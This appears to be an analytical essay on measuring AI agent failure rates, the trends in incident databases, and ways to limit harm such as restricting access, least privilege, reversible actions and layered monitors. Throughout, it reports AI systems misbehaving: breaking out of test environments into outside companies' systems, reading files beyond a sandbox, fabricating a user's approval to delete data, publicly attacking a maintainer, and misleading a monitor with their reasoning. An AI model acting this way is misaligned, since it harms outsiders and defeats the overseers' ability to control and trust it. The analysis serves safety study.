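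If Mythos 5.2 behaved perfectly in the 43% of test conversations where awareness of being tested affected it, and behaved in the other 57% as it does in real use, its true failure rate would be about 1.75 times the measured one, a difference of 0.24 nines. The gap would be larger if models mostly recognized the tests that offered the greatest temptation, which seems likely because extreme situations tend to look artificial. But awareness can also make behavior worse. In a simulated business, Fable 5 justified fixing prices partly on the grounds that nobody real would suffer. When Anthropic suppressed Mythos 5's internal signs of awareness, the model's behavior did not change dramatically.

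The most serious gap comes from failures that no test anticipated. Anthropic says its pre-release audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 was misaligned to this degree. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. On July 24, six days before Anthropic disclosed the first three break-ins, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low". In September the company raised its overall risk assessment to "low", citing uncertainty from the incidents.

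Outside testers have found problems that Anthropic's own tests missed. One partner caught Fable 5.1 using a software flaw to read files outside its test environment, then discovered that Fable 5 had already done the same thing without anyone noticing. Anthropic rates the incident as low severity. It also acknowledges that its automated audit includes few very long tasks and few cases of several agents working together, both of which are becoming more common in real use.

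Anthropic adds a test once it knows about a failure. Its evaluation of Mythos 5.2 has a section on publishing harmful material to public software libraries (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, contents list). Testing for a known failure makes a repeat less likely, but falling failure rates on such tests partly reflect work on known problems. A model can improve on all of them and still fail in a new way.

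Monitoring real work avoids some of these problems. Anthropic monitors most of its staff's use of its models, and found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 each circumvented restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions (single outputs from the model). In one case, Fable 5.1 needed a user's approval to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. A rate of 0.01% per completion would mean a violation in about 1% of agent sessions with a hundred completions. Anthropic published the same upper limit for both models, so the figures don't show whether the rate fell from one to the next.

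More testing cannot settle whether models have become less prone to the rarest failures. Anthropic writes that some behaviors are so rare that no feasible number of simulated investigations could measure them well. These may include severe failures, for which the required failure rate is lowest.

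## Are incidents in the world rising, and why?

Most public counts of AI incidents are rising, but none shows whether AI systems fail more often per use. Reports of AI systems acting against their users' wishes rose almost fivefold between October 2025 and March 2026. Over about the same months, traffic through OpenAI's API grew 2.5-fold, so the number of incidents would probably have risen even at a constant failure rate. Companies' internal logs are more useful for estimating a rate because the companies know how many runs they searched, but so far they have published single snapshots rather than trends.

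### Five months of posts on X

The most systematic count of misbehavior in real use comes from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London research organization. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) counts cases of scheming, which it defines as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. It also counts "scheming-related" behavior, which may be misaligned without being covert, such as deleting files the user had tried to protect. The count therefore includes many ordinary misaligned actions.

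They collected and scored the cases in four steps:

1. They gathered posts on X from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026 that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or shock, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. This produced 3.39 million posts.
2. A cheap language model removed posts that were clearly irrelevant, with instructions to keep borderline ones. That left 183,420 posts, or 5.4%.
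3. Claude Opus 4.6 read each remaining post and its screenshots, and scored the evidence from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires a transcript or screenshot in which a mundane explanation is less plausible than scheming-related behavior. Only 895 posts scored 5 or more.
4. The researchers merged posts about the same event, which left 698 incidents.

The count rose 4.9-fold, from 65 incidents in the first month to 319 in the last. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, and the number of posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold.

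Most of the evidence was only moderately strong. About three-quarters of the incidents scored 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. The incident that scored 8 involved an agent that had submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

Most of the harm was small or reversible, but one coding agent destroyed a live system holding two and a half years of student work, and another agent sent about $270,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger who had asked for a small sum. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that incompetence could explain many of the more severe cases just as well as scheming.

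The scoring seems reasonable, but the researchers checked it on only 52 posts. Agreement was 0.70 between two human experts and 0.77 between Opus 4.6 and their consensus, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A check that small can't rule out a low rate of false alarms, and even a low rate would matter because so few posts qualify. If the model wrongly passed 0.2% of the screened posts, those would account for about 370 of the 895.

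False alarms probably don't explain the rise in incidents. At a constant error rate, false alarms would have grown only 1.7 times, as fast as the number of screened posts. If one in every 1,000 screened posts had been wrongly counted as an incident, genuine incidents would have risen from about 34 to 266, almost eightfold.

### Four causes of a rising count

A count of incidents depends on how many failures people notice and report as well as on how many occur. If r is the share of failures that end up in the count, then

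recorded incidents = N × p × r

where N is the volume of use and p is the failure rate, as before. Four things can raise the count:

- *More use* raises N. Several popular agent products appeared during the study, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can connect to their email and other accounts.
- *A higher failure rate* raises p. This is the only one of the four that means the systems have become less reliable.
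- *Greater severity* raises r, because people notice a deleted database more readily than a misnamed file.
- *More reporting* also raises r. People may post more often because the subject is in the news, or because more of them know what scheming means.

The third cause can have a large effect. Suppose agents keep failing a million times a month, but the share of failures bad enough for someone to post about rises from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 4,000. The monthly count then rises from 50 to 250.

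The table shows what a 4.9-fold rise in recorded incidents would imply about the failure rate under different assumptions. The factor of 2.5 is the growth in OpenAI's API traffic, the factor of 1.7 is the growth in screened posts, and the fivefold growth in use is hypothetical.

| Growth in use | Growth in the share of failures recorded | Implied change in the failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 4.9 times higher |
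| 2.5 times | None | 2 times higher |
| 2.5 times | 1.7 times | 1.15 times higher |
| 5 times | None | About the same |
| 5 times | 1.7 times | 42% lower |

All five rows fit the data. The first is implausible because agent use certainly grew, but there is no good way to choose among the other four. The API traffic data come from one developer and include much traffic unrelated to agents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues use the 1.7-fold growth in posts as a baseline, and incidents rose much faster. This is fair evidence that the rise wasn't only due to more people discussing the subject. But the amount of discussion is a poor measure of hours of agent use. A programmer who ran an agent for an hour a week in October and for 20 hours a week in March might post about AI no more often, yet would give the agent 20 times as many opportunities to misbehave. The kind of post could also change. Someone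 who moves from a chatbot to a coding agent can post screenshots of logs when something goes wrong, and posts with clear evidence score a 5.

The researchers acknowledge that measuring a model's tendency to scheme would require knowing how many interactions gave it the chance to do so, and their method cannot count these. They list wider use, changes in reporting and changes in the models as possible causes of the increase, but do not choose between them.

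### The summer count

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that the count almost doubled from June to July 2026, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the figures as 158 and 306.

If the observatory's method has stayed the same, July was no worse than the end of the original study. The observatory found about ten incidents a day in February and March, five in June and ten again in July. June was unusually quiet, so comparing July only with June exaggerates the trend.

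Use of agents kept growing in the meantime. At the rate suggested by OpenAI's incomplete figures, fivefold in seven months, it would have nearly tripled between late February and mid-July. With a flat count of recorded incidents, the number per use would have fallen by about two-thirds. The same reasoning that treats the winter figures as evidence that agents became less reliable would treat this fall as evidence that they improved. Neither conclusion is safe, because people may also lose interest in reporting incidents. A user who posted a screenshot the first time an agent ignored an instruction may not bother the fifth time.

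The observatory believes its figures understate the problem, because it counts an incident only if someone notices it, recognizes it as significant and posts it on X. Most of this year's cases came from software developers. One of the others came from an Australian gym member, whose OpenClaw agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular class to get its user a place.

Most incidents still did no significant harm, according to Eastern Eye, but the observatory classed a growing share as more severe. It rates severity by the degree of deception or misalignment, so the trend doesn't necessarily mean that the average incident did more harm.

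### Searching company logs

Developers, unlike the observatory, can divide the number of incidents by the number of runs. In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a system that monitors the coding agents its staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that over five months the system checked tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. It raised none at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

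If there were 50 million runs, OpenAI's system raised one moderate alert per 50,000, which would be 4.7 nines. The rate of genuine misbehavior could be lower, because many of the alerts came from staff who were trying to provoke it. It could also be higher, because the monitor may have missed some. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they hadn't. That is encouraging, but employees tend to report what is easy to see, so the comparison is weak evidence that the monitor catches actions an agent hides.

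Zero alerts at the highest level in 50 million runs would imply, at 95% confidence, that such cases occur in fewer than about 1 in 17 million runs, if the monitor catches every case. If it catches only one in ten, the limit rises to about 1 in 1.7 million. Either rate would be reassuring, but only for the runs that OpenAI monitored. The model that later broke into Hugging Face was running without such monitoring, so these figures don't cover the kind of run in which the company's worst known failure occurred.

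Anthropic's searches show how much a measured failure rate depends on which transcripts are counted. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three of the four break-ins described earlier. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. These contained the fourth break-in, and Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which is investigating the incidents independently.

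The company then ran the much wider search mentioned earlier. It covered 481 million transcripts, including other safety tests, training exercises and the logs of subagents, the helper agents that a model starts during a task. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe.

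The four incidents involved seven runs, six of them in the first three incidents Anthropic found. Six in 141,000 is about 1 in 24,000, whereas seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. The second rate is nearly 3,000 times lower, but this doesn't make the models 3,000 times safer, because most of the added transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The first rate is more relevant to hacking tests with an open internet connection, and the second mainly shows that such break-ins were uncommon elsewhere in Anthropic's testing and training.

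Neither figure measures how often Claude fails for customers, who give it different tasks and use it with additional safeguards. The wide search was also limited to severe incidents and relied on Claude to judge them, although Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's monitors.

These logs could show a trend if the companies repeated the same search on comparable runs. For now, OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures can't be compared, because they searched different kinds of work for different things. Outsiders can't make the comparison either, because, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out, only the developer can analyze incident reports that it keeps internal.

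### Tens of thousands under investigation

In September 2026 the public learned that AI companies had had far more incidents internally than they had disclosed. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had taken steps that evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping from test environments, hijacking websites and trying to get around monitors. Mills's unnamed sources expected the total to grow.

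The figure is hard to interpret because it combines testing with real use, and failed attempts with successful ones. In some of the tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Most of the cases were not known to have caused harm outside the companies, although the investigations were still under way.

The total also depends on how many test runs the companies conduct, which Mills puts at hundreds of thousands or more. In one set of tests, where the task was impossible without escaping the test environment, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. Thirty thousand incidents would be 3% of a million runs but 0.006% of 481 million.

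A few of the cases OpenAI has disclosed affected outsiders. Its agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some belonging to the US government. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe. In that case, hundreds of agents coordinated through a message board to improve their performance on a hacking test. OpenAI paused training its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

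By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agent misbehavior, most of which occurred in May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A chart of these cases by publication date would show a surge in the autumn, when the company was looking for them. Some of the recent rise in public concern reflects more searching rather than more failures.

### What the incident databases count

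The two best-known public databases go back further, but they cover all kinds of AI and depend heavily on news reports. The AI Incident Database has human editors who review each submission. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022.

The other is a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. It automatically scans news in several languages. In early 2026, its six-month average was 326 incidents a month, with a peak of 435 in January. At the average rate, it would record about 3,900 a year, almost 11 times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. A gap that large between two counts of AI incidents suggests that the collection method affects the total more than a year's change in AI does.

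The databases also define incidents differently. As *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) explains, the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses in which an AI system is "implicated". The OECD counts events in which AI leads to certain harms, and puts events that could plausibly lead to them in a separate category. Neither definition requires the AI system to malfunction. For example, AI Incident Database entry 1697 concerns a police officer who used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing, which does not count as a system failure when calculating a failure rate.

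One entry can also cover many events. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry in its monitor, based on a news story about the 300-odd cases that CLTR's observatory found in July.

Editors' choices can also create apparent trends. The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because an editor noticed reports of faked election videos there and worked backward through the local news. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs. Many of the new entries describe events from 2025 or earlier, and Our World in Data notes in *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) that the totals for past years keep changing.

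Agents barely appear in this record. Only 11 of the 148 entries fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, whereas CLTR's observatory counted 464 incidents in June and July alone. News coverage favors deaths, scandals and famous names, and seldom includes incidents such as a programmer losing files. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that the databases overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. Differences in what journalists cover may therefore explain why deepfakes and scams appear to be growing much faster than agent failures.

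The OECD says on its website that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share adjusts for growth in AI news but not for growth in AI use, so it is the wrong measure for estimating a failure rate. If reporters write twice as many stories about AI investments and product launches, the share of stories about incidents falls even if the systems are no safer.

Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where incidents can be measured against use, because companies testing them in California must report both collisions and miles driven. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, compared these records with the AI Incident Database. The database held only 75 self-driving incidents from more than ten years, and reports appeared an average of 170 days after the events. The researchers tried to correct such counts for delays, media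 attention and growth in use, but concluded that statistical models alone were not enough. They recommend that panels of experts judge whether a kind of harm is growing faster than use, as health officials do when data on an epidemic are incomplete.

One attempt to compare incidents with use across AI as a whole gives a hopeful result. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, combines the AI Incident Database with disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic, US reports of child sexual abuse material, and complaints under the EU's Digital Services Act. It reports that incidents have declined relative to use. (It calls this a fall in the "usage-to-incidents ratio", but its reasoning makes sense only if the ratio is incidents per use.)

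The paper argues that the true decline is probably steeper, since some of its sources count the same event more than once and companies have become better at detecting abuse. But it also suggests that the AI Incident Database misses a growing share of incidents, because AI is becoming routine and each case attracts less coverage. This would make the decline look steeper than it is. If the share of incidents that reached the database halved, recorded incidents would fall by 50% relative to use even if the failure rate stayed the same.

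## Is a lower failure rate the only way to limit harm?

The required failure rate is B / (N × S), where B is the harm limit, N is the volume of use and S is the severity of each failure. A developer can meet it more easily if somebody raises the limit, restricts use or makes each failure less harmful. All three have drawbacks, and none can replace better reliability for long if use and severity keep growing.

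### A limit that grows with use

Suppose a chatbot gives medical advice to ten times as many people as last year and harms ten times as many. Under a fixed limit on total harm, the service has become ten times worse, even though each user is as safe as before and many more people have benefited. This is why people often judge road safety by deaths per mile. A country could end road deaths by banning cars, but it would lose the benefits of driving.

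A limit per use avoids this problem. If b is the harm that somebody will tolerate per use, the total limit is B = b × N, and the required failure rate becomes

p = (b × N) / (N × S) = b / S

The volume of use cancels out, leaving the severity of each failure in the calculation. The table shows both kinds of limit for a service that starts with one million queries a day, one unit of harm per failure and a limit of ten units of harm a day.

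| Change | Required rate, fixed limit | Required rate, limit per query | Daily harm allowed, limit per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| Ten times the use | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| Ten times the severity | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| Both | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 |

The limit could also grow more slowly than use. A person's first few questions to a chatbot are probably each worth more than the thousandth, so doubling use may not double the benefits. If the limit rose with the square root of use, a tenfold increase in use would require half a nine of extra reliability instead of a whole nine.

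The case for a growing limit is even stronger where AI replaces people who make more mistakes. Suppose people get 1% of a type of task wrong and an AI system gets 0.5% wrong. Over ten million tasks, the system would make 50,000 errors where people would have made 100,000. A fixed limit on AI errors doesn't count the human errors prevented, so it might block a change that halves the total.

That argument applies only to uses that replace human work. If these make up a share f of all uses, the net change in errors per use is 0.5% − (f × 1%), so total errors rise unless f is at least half. Most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, and people might otherwise never have asked anyone some of those questions.

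In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that safety-critical AI should not be judged against human error rates, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A fault in a model can harm all its users at once, whereas a doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients. The comparison with people is fairer for routine mistakes, such as a wrong figure on an invoice, because the harm is much the same whether a person or an AI makes them.

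### Chauncey Starr and accepted risk

Starr (1969), *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk*, is the classic attempt to measure how much risk people accept in return for benefits. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, looked for patterns in national accident records, assuming that past behavior reveals what society will tolerate. He measured risk per hour of exposure, so his method lets total deaths grow as more people take part in an activity.

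Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his three main conclusions:

- People accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones.
- The risk of dying from disease seems to serve as a yardstick for judging other risks.
- The acceptable risk rises roughly with the third power of the benefit, so a doubling of the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.

If the factor of 1,000 applied to AI, the failure rate for harm to outsiders would have to be three nines better than the rate for harm to willing users. The companies that Claude models broke into during hacking tests were outsiders who had not agreed to take any risk.

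But this result depends on how the data are analysed. When Otway and Cohen reanalysed Starr's own data, they mostly did not find a third-power relationship. Part of the evidence for it came from miners, whose accident rates rose steeply with their wages. Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour as ordinary pay, arguing that only the rest could be compensation for danger, and the relationship became roughly linear. Starr's data on voluntary activities fitted a power of 1.8. For involuntary activities, Otway and Cohen dropped a point for natural hazards that Starr had placed arbitrarily. The remaining data fitted a sixth power, but there were only three points.

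Depending on which exponent is right, doubling the benefit would justify 2, 3.5 or 64 times the risk. Otway and Cohen also found the factor of 1,000 speculative, because the fitted curves for voluntary and involuntary risks cross. They accepted that people tolerate more risk when they expect more benefit and have some control over the outcome. That supports the general idea of raising the risk limit as the benefit grows, but doesn't show by how much. The exponents also concern the benefit to each person, so they don't justify a higher risk per person merely because a service has more users.

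A limit on each person's risk can look strict and still allow many deaths when enough people are exposed. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, Starr recommended that nuclear power should expose nobody to more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year. That limit would allow 120,000 deaths a year among OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that the UK nuclear industry treats a yearly risk of one in a million as "broadly acceptable", which would still allow 1,200 deaths a year among the same number of people.

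### When benefits can't pay for harm

A growing limit on harm is easiest to defend when the people at risk are also the people who benefit. A ChatGPT user who occasionally gets a wrong answer may still be better off overall. But the security company whose database Claude Mythos 5 entered gained nothing from the exercise, and additional satisfied customers elsewhere would not have compensated it.

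Starr observed that society had reached acceptable balances of benefit and cost by trial, error and correction. Carmakers could learn from early crashes because those crashes did little harm relative to society as a whole. Catastrophes are a harder problem, because nobody can rely on trial and error when a single error might be too large to recover from.

A limit per use also lets the chance of catastrophe rise as use grows. In the earlier example, a hundredfold increase in messages raised it from 1% a year to about 60%. The benefits might also be a hundred times larger, but few people would accept that risk to get them.

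In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) doubt that anyone can do such calculations for catastrophic AI risk. They argue that estimates of its probability have no sound basis because there are no comparable past events or precise models, and that experts' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They also think nobody can reliably measure the benefits that restrictions would prevent. If they are right, a limit on catastrophic risk that scales with benefits is even harder to set than a fixed one, because it requires estimating both the risk and the benefits.

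Public tolerance may not depend on the failure rate either. Boeing's engineers feared in the 1990s that more crashes would alarm people even if each flight was safer. Some regulators also consider total exposure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that, when evaluating medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration considers the chance of a malfunction, the chance that the malfunction harms a patient, and the number of patients exposed. These factors closely match p, S and N.

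Who chooses the limit also matters. Khlaaf and Myers West, following Starr, argue that in a democracy technologists should estimate risks and public institutions should decide which are acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored one company 0% on whether it had consulted the public or regulators about which risks are acceptable. A company that sets its own limit per use has a conflict of interest, because more use raises both its revenue and the total harm the limit permits.

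A reasonable compromise is to set a limit per use for ordinary errors that fall mainly on willing users, and a fixed limit on the total for catastrophes and serious harm to outsiders. To stay within the fixed limit, the rate of these more serious failures must keep falling as use grows.

### Counting only the added harm

Some of the harm people do with AI would have happened anyway, because they could have found the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds compared with a baseline, such as a world without that model.

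*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends this approach for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, but not for harms that AI creates. It says the increase should be stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. It also warns that the right baseline is often unclear. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* lists several possible baselines, including human performance, the state of the world at some earlier date and the company's own previous model.

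The choice of baseline can decide the result. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* compares two baselines, a world without modern AI and one that already contains the riskiest available models, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they use. Suppose each new model makes a certain kind of attack 10% more common than it was just before the release. After ten releases, attacks are 2.6 times as common as at the start, even though no single release increased them by more than 10%.

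Some companies, including OpenAI, use competitors' models as a baseline when deciding whether to relax their own safeguards. The GovAI report points out that a company may misjudge a competitor's model, and that one careless release could lead many companies to relax theirs at once. It also notes that accidents, such as harmful health advice, are likely to increase with the number of users.

The competitor baseline is easier to defend for misuse than for ordinary errors, because an attacker can switch models. If a second chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, it endangers its own users, whom the first chatbot had never harmed.

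### Restricting who can use a model

A developer can reduce the volume of the most dangerous uses without reducing ordinary use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* describes the scheme, Project Glasswing, whose members included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic offered them $100 million in credits to find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had a comparable model.

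Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, 99% of which had not yet been fixed. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The same article also said there were elements of a publicity stunt, and noted that OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of disinformation and spam, yet society had adjusted to its more capable successors. That is a fair warning about exaggerated fears, but GPT-2, unlike this model, couldn't break into networks.

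How much a delay helps depends on how fast defenders work. If they fix 20% of the remaining flaws each month, 64% will still be open after two months, 26% after six and 7% after a year. The South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public after about two months.

Restricting access can also fail. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group on Discord got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, apparently by guessing its web address. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Meanwhile, Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that CISA, the US government's cyber defense agency, still lacked access.

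Even a few outsiders getting into a restricted system can undo much of the benefit of restricting access. Suppose 10,000 vetted users each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm in a year, which gives 0.01 expected incidents. If 20 outsiders get in and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance, they add 0.2 expected incidents, 20 times as many as all the vetted users together. These numbers are invented, but people who break into a restricted system are probably more dangerous on average than those who pass a background check.

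Restrictions also burden defenders. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the release of a new model in June at the Trump administration's request. At about the same time, Anthropic was restoring some organizations' access to Mythos, according to *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026), so those organizations had been without it for a while.

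Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access that security professionals have been able to apply for since October. Vetted customers get Anthropic's most capable models with fewer filters. The filters on its public models block most security work and, Anthropic acknowledges, some legitimate programming. The scheme is more flexible than a list of chosen companies, but a volunteer who maintains an important piece of free software may find it harder to qualify than a large security firm would.

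Open-weight models limit how long any of these schemes can work. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and the developer can no longer restrict or monitor its users or withdraw the model. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, say that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They accept that restricting access may help in the short run, but argue that governments should use the time to strengthen schools, hospitals, power grids and other poorly defended targets. They consider Project Glasswing important but insufficient.

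They also warn that longer delays would require much harsher controls. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI does not depend on a scarce material such as enriched uranium, so a government that wanted to stop a capability from spreading would need to control open-weight releases and perhaps research. The argument is persuasive for capabilities that others will soon reproduce, but weaker for a new capability that could cause a catastrophe before defenders are ready, because even a few months of delay could then matter a great deal.

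*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) assesses open-weight releases by their marginal risk, or how much risk they add. It considers this risk minimal if a model only copies what is already cheap and easy to get, and calls for the most intensive testing when a model is more capable than the best closed models. But it cautions that a comparison on release day isn't enough, since people can later fine-tune an open model in ways that weaken its safeguards.

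### Fewer permissions and reversible actions

The surest way to stop an agent from deleting a database is to deny the agent access to it. Under the computer security principle of "least privilege", each person or program gets only the access that a task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this principle for AI, along with circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and actions that people can reverse.

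Making actions reversible can greatly reduce the harm from each failure. Suppose a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, its staff notice 95% of wrongful deletions in that time, and restoring a file does 1% as much harm as losing it. The average harm per wrongful deletion is then 0.05 + (0.95 × 0.01), or about 6% of what it would be if no files could be restored. The coding agent that destroyed two and a half years of student work would have done far less damage if there had been a backup it couldn't reach. But some actions, such as sending an email or leaking a password, can't be undone. A spending cap would have been more useful against the agent that sent a stranger $270,000 in cryptocurrency.

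Narayanan and Kapoor argue that asking a person to confirm every action removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer systems that refer only uncertain or risky decisions to people.

Human review may catch more harmful actions if it covers only the riskiest ones. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of them harmful. A reviewer who must approve all 1,000 might pay so little attention that they have only a 30% chance of catching the harmful one. If a filter instead picks out the 50 riskiest actions, with a 90% chance of including the harmful one, and the reviewer has an 80% chance of catching it when it is included, the overall chance of catching it rises to 72%, and the reviewer checks a twentieth as many actions. The reviewer's approval must also reach the system through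 a channel the agent can't write to. Otherwise the agent could supply the approval itself, as Claude Fable 5.1 once did when its user had given none.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less critical jobs. That should expose common faults, but a rare one can go unnoticed even in a long trial. Companies also have a commercial reason to extend a system's permissions early, especially when outsiders would bear much of the harm.

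Anthropic has tightened permissions since its models broke into outside systems. It concluded that its hacking evaluations had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It now uses software that can block an attempted escape before it runs, end the task and alert a person. It also asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first is still a clear instruction if a connection is left open by mistake. As part of a wider security effort that began in April, it cut the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default.

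### Defenses outside the AI system

Some misuse is almost impossible to recognize from the conversation alone. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email to steal a password. Each step, such as finding a target's public profile or writing a persuasive message, may look innocent. Nothing in the request shows whether the email is for phishing or marketing, so a model will either help some criminals or refuse many honest customers.

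Email filters, browser warnings and staff training can still stop a phishing attack, whichever model wrote the message. Companies that make synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whether or not the customer used AI. These defenses also reduce harm from open-weight models, which a developer's safeguards cannot do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main defenses against misuse and misaligned systems should be of this kind. They point out that AI can help defenders find weaknesses in their own systems before attackers do. In a later essay, they write that software that finds flaws faster than people has been freely available for years and has become a standard defensive tool. But they concede that teenagers could bring down major websites for a period in the early internet, and that governments have invested too little in this kind of protection. Defensive tools also don't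 help organizations that never use them, such as a hospital with outdated software.

Reducing severity can offset the growth in expected harm, but only for a time. In the earlier illustration, use and severity together multiplied expected harm by 4.5 in each model generation. A company that cut severity tenfold through tighter permissions would offset about one and a half generations of that growth. After that, it would need another cut in severity or a lower failure rate.

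### When safeguards fail together

Developers usually combine several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. If two layers have failure rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = p₁ × P(second fails, given that the first has failed)

The last term equals p₂ only if the layers fail independently. In that case, three layers that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 0.1%. But suppose each layer still misses 10% when tested alone, and 5% of harmful actions get past all three because of a shared weakness. The table compares the two cases.

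| Number of layers | Combined miss rate if independent | Combined miss rate with a shared weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.0% |

With three layers, the shared weakness makes the true failure rate 50 times the expected one, and a fourth layer barely helps.

Mythos 5 and its monitor shared a weakness of this sort, and the model's mistaken reasoning misled the monitor. Other safeguards did better on the same incidents. Anthropic reports that its new live monitors caught the behavior reliably, and that the software that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three main break-ins. These results are encouraging, although Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents and knew what they had to catch.

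Layers are more likely to be independent if they rely on different information. A rule that blocks outgoing network traffic doesn't read the model's reasoning, so an argument can't change what it blocks. It can still fail for other reasons, such as a configuration error or an unknown software flaw. A model's arguments are also less likely to influence a monitor that sees only its actions than one that reads its explanations, but the first monitor may miss a plan that the explanations would have revealed. Using both monitors makes sense if each can raise an alarm on its own.

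Developers can check for shared weaknesses by testing all the layers against the same attacks and counting how often they all fail on the same attack. Multiplying the failure rates from separate tests would miss these weaknesses, because it assumes the layers fail independently.
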